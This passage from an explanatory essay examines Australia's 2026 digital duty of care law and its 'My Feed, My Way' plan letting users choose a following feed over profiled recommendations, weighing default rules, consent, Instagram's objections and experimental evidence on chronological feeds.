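Australia's law is mainly about safety. It creates a "digital duty of care", which requires online services to protect people from serious harm. It also lets the government require controls over feeds. The government calls its plan for those controls "My Feed, My Way".

The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes a plan under which platforms would notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. That feed could include personalised recommendations, or it could show the friends and creators a person follows. The choice would be for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media.

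Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but under Australia's plan, an app should keep opening on that feed once a person has chosen it. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows a local football club for its fixtures and also watches a few clips from overseas clubs. A recommender might fill the opening screen with more clips. If the person chose the following feed on Friday, it should still open first on Saturday.

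Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, and the government announced a 12-month transition. The law gave the communications minister, Anika Wells, the power to specify which services must offer the choice and how their controls should work, so the vote alone didn't add a control to any app. Her department has been consulting on those rules. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), shows how such a power can work by letting the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which help people manage how a service's features operate for them.

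The bill changed considerably between September and November, as the table shows.

| | September draft | Law passed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Can the minister add new kinds of harmful content? | Yes | No, parliament has to amend the law |
| Content that platforms needn't suppress | No general list | Includes journalism, academic research and public health material |
| Maximum penalty for a company | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
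| Can users sue for harm themselves? | No | Yes |

The minister's power to define new harms had caused a backlash, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), and critics worried about political censorship. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the right to sue came from a deal with the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate. The minister kept the power over feed controls, so the details that matter most to Ana are still to come.

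One of those details is the order of posts in the following feed. GeekRadar points out that the government's description specifies which accounts the posts come from but not how the service ranks them. A platform could therefore show Ana only posts from accounts she follows but rank first whatever she is most likely to watch at midnight. That would meet the Australian description but not Article 38, because the ranking would rely on profiling. TikTok's list of popular videos would meet Article 38 but not the Australian description, because it avoids profiling but includes videos from accounts the user doesn't follow.

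Choosing the following feed also doesn't necessarily stop the app from collecting data. The app could still record how long Ana looks at each post and use that for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements.

The draft defines a recommender as any service that can select material using information associated with a person's account and display it to them. The list of accounts Ana follows is such information, so on a literal reading a feed of posts from those accounts would be a recommender. The rules will therefore need to distinguish between what Ana has deliberately chosen and what a company has inferred about her.

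### People who ignore the question

In September Wells ruled out making recommendations "opt-in" by default, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. The government's announcement describes a notification with two options but does not specify what happens to people who ignore it. If they keep their existing feed, most will presumably continue to get recommendations.

Suppose a platform notifies 100 users that they can choose between a following feed and recommendations. Fifteen choose the following feed, 25 choose recommendations, and 60 swipe the message away. If recommendations are the default, 15 people end up with the following feed. If recommendations start only when someone asks for them, 75 people do, because the default decides the feed for the 60 who made no choice. A third option is to make people choose before they can use the app, although some would then tap whichever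 button looked quicker.

Teach Us Consent, the group behind Australia's "Fix Our Feeds" campaign, originally wanted feeds to default to chronological posts from followed accounts. It now considers Australia's choice consistent with its opt-in approach, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The two are consistent if the platform requires every user to answer, but much less so if it treats no answer as consent.

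In December 2026 the group launched a similar campaign in the UK, with support from former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand, Plan International UK and the men's health charity Movember. The group commissioned a poll of 1,966 UK adults, in which 90% worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. That figure doesn't measure how many adults would turn off their own recommendations. The UK government replied that it is introducing a ban on social media for under-16s, which wouldn't give adults like Ana any choice over their feeds.

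A stricter Irish proposal, People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (2026), would ban profiling-based recommendations on video-sharing services for adults who haven't opted in. Services would have to give these adults alternatives. The bill would also ban recommender algorithms altogether for under-18s and for anyone whose age a service doesn't know. The bill would protect people who never open the settings, but adults who didn't want to prove their age would lose recommendations too.

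### Consent as a condition of autonomy

Supporters of these laws argue that people can't control a feed that profiles them without their agreement. On this view, Ana should decide whether a company may draw conclusions from her behaviour before anyone asks whether the conclusions are accurate. Chanel Contos, the founder of Teach Us Consent, says the aim is to return autonomy to individuals. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* includes a similar argument, that opting out reclaims choice rather than restricting it.

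Using an app is weak evidence of consent to profiling when the profiled feed is the only convenient one. Someone might put up with profiling because their friends use the app, or might not know that another feed exists. Asking users clearly whether they want recommendations would separate those who do from those who have merely never refused them. Ben, who is happy with his late-night clips, could keep them with a single tap.

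But consenting to profiling doesn't ensure that the feed will serve someone well. If Ana agrees to it because she wants to discover jazz musicians, the company can use the same permission to find clips that keep her awake. She has agreed to the use of her data but has had no say in the objective weights. People who hold the user-control view would therefore regard her choice as only a first step towards user control.

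Refusing may not solve Ana's problem either. If she picks the following feed at noon and her platform honours the choice, as the Dutch court requires, she can still switch back at half past midnight, because Article 27 lets people change their choice at any time. Delaying changes until the next morning would suit her better, but a platform that imposed this on everyone would probably break the law. One solution would be to let Ana request the delay herself, although the Act doesn't mention this.

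### The warning from Instagram

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued against the Australian plan at a press briefing in September 2026. He said that when people turn off Instagram's recommendation system, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. He attributed this to chronological feeds filling up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, so people miss more of what they want to see.

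Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that legislators want people to spend less time on the platform. This is a reasonable answer on engagement, which can fall because people no longer scroll for longer than they want to. But it doesn't answer the claim about satisfaction. If people like the new feed much less, a defender of the law has to explain why they should have it.

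Constantin takes the point about brands more seriously but partly blames Instagram, arguing that professional accounts post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them. A platform can fix this problem without profiling. Suppose Ana follows ten friends who each post once a day and two shops that each post 45 times a day. In chronological order, her friends supply only 10 of 100 posts. If the platform shows at most five posts a day from any account, her friends supply 10 of 20. The rule is the same for everyone and infers nothing about Ana. An unhelpful chronological feed is therefore a reason to build a better feed without profiling, as well as an argument for recommendations.

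### Experiments with chronological feeds

Facebook's own research gives Mosseri some support. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment. Then It Gave Up*, reported that the company largely turned off ranking for 0.05% of its users in an internal test in February 2018. Those users hid 50% more posts, which suggests they liked the feed less. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on one. An Australian-style following feed could leave those posts out, so the test may overstate how much people would dislike such a feed.

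*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, conducted with Meta around the 2020 US election. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, the platforms showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

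Volunteers with the normal Facebook feed spent 1.73 times as long on the platform each day as the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 1.37 times as long, a fall of about 21%. On Instagram the figures were 2.07 and 1.84, a fall of 11%. These are substantial losses for a company that sells advertising, but far smaller than Mosseri's 50%. His figure is only roughly comparable, because engagement also includes likes and comments, which can fall by more than time does, and because "as much as 50%" describes the largest fall rather than a typical one.

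With the chronological feed, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from politically moderate friends. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made emergency changes during the election period that temporarily reduced untrustworthy news in the normal feed. The chronological feed might have compared more favourably at another time.

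After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in political polarisation or knowledge. This is a good reason not to promise that a feed without ranking will reduce hostility between parties. It has little bearing on Ana's claim to one, because she might want a chronological feed for reasons unrelated to her political opinions.

Newer research on X shows that turning off an algorithm may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch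 significantly affected hostility between parties.

The researchers found a likely reason, which is that the algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists and users kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A following feed can therefore still reflect a platform's earlier recommendations. If Ana followed twenty comedy accounts because her feed kept suggesting them, their posts will still appear in her following feed unless she goes through the list and unfollows the ones she no longer wants.

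Evidence on satisfaction is harder to find. In Milli and colleagues' survey, Twitter users liked the engagement-based feed only slightly more than the chronological one, and for political posts they preferred the chronological feed. This small overall difference doesn't support a claim that satisfaction falls sharply, but it may not apply to Instagram, because Twitter in 2023 was mostly text-based and people go to Instagram largely for photos and videos. Meta could settle the matter for Instagram by publishing its satisfaction scores, how it measured them and how long the tests lasted.

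### When people choose for themselves

Even if Mosseri is right about the average, his figures come from turning off recommendations for a random group, which includes many people who would never have asked for that. A law that guaranteed a choice of feeds would mainly affect people who want the change.

Suppose a platform has 100 users and measures satisfaction in points. Switching to a following feed would lower satisfaction by 2 points each for 80 users and raise it by 3 points each for the other 20. If the platform switches everyone, average satisfaction falls by 1 point. If it offers a choice and only the 20 switch, the average rises by 0.6. A company could therefore report the first result truthfully, but that result wouldn't be a good argument against offering the choice.

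The average matters much more when the law sets the default. Under an opt-in rule, people who ignore the question get a feed they may like less, and the Facebook and Instagram results suggest that many of them would spend less time there. Defenders of opt-in can reply that these people can turn recommendations on with one tap, but that helps only if the option is easy to find. The Dutch court required Meta to make the opposite choice easy to find.

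People's choices aren't perfect evidence either. Someone might try the following feed for an evening, find it dull and switch back, even though they would have preferred it after a month of following new accounts. A useful trial would let people choose, then check after several months whether they had kept their choice and were glad of it. The Australian government could build such a trial into the transition by asking platforms to publish how many people chose each feed and how many later switched.

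### Choices beyond on and off

Some critics of an off switch want users to have more choices. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026) objects that an all-or-nothing choice leaves little room for nuanced preferences. Ana, for example, wants recommendations of new jazz musicians during the day and no clips after midnight. She gets both from the profiled feed and would lose them by switching to the feed of accounts she follows.

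This is a good objection to relying on the switch alone, but a less convincing one to having it, because a platform can offer finer controls as well. The switch also gives people a fallback when those controls fail. If Ana removes comedy and the ranking replaces it with true crime, she can leave the profiled feed instead of rejecting one topic after another.

An article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre, takes this position. It calls an off switch a sensible start and suggests that people could also choose among feeds from many providers. A news organisation might run one that favours verified reporting, and a university one that highlights research. Bluesky already works this way. To do the same, the largest platforms would have to let outside developers rank their posts, which neither the Digital Services Act nor the Australian plan requires.

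The Australian draft left room for finer controls. It listed "control over the kind of content that is recommended" as an example of a user empowerment tool, and let the minister specify tools by how much control they give people. Rules based on such wording could include Trattner's proposal that a removed topic stay out for a stated period. They could also require platforms to let people lower the weight given to predicted comments or limit recommendations to certain hours. Ana could then keep her jazz recommendations and see only her friends' posts after midnight.
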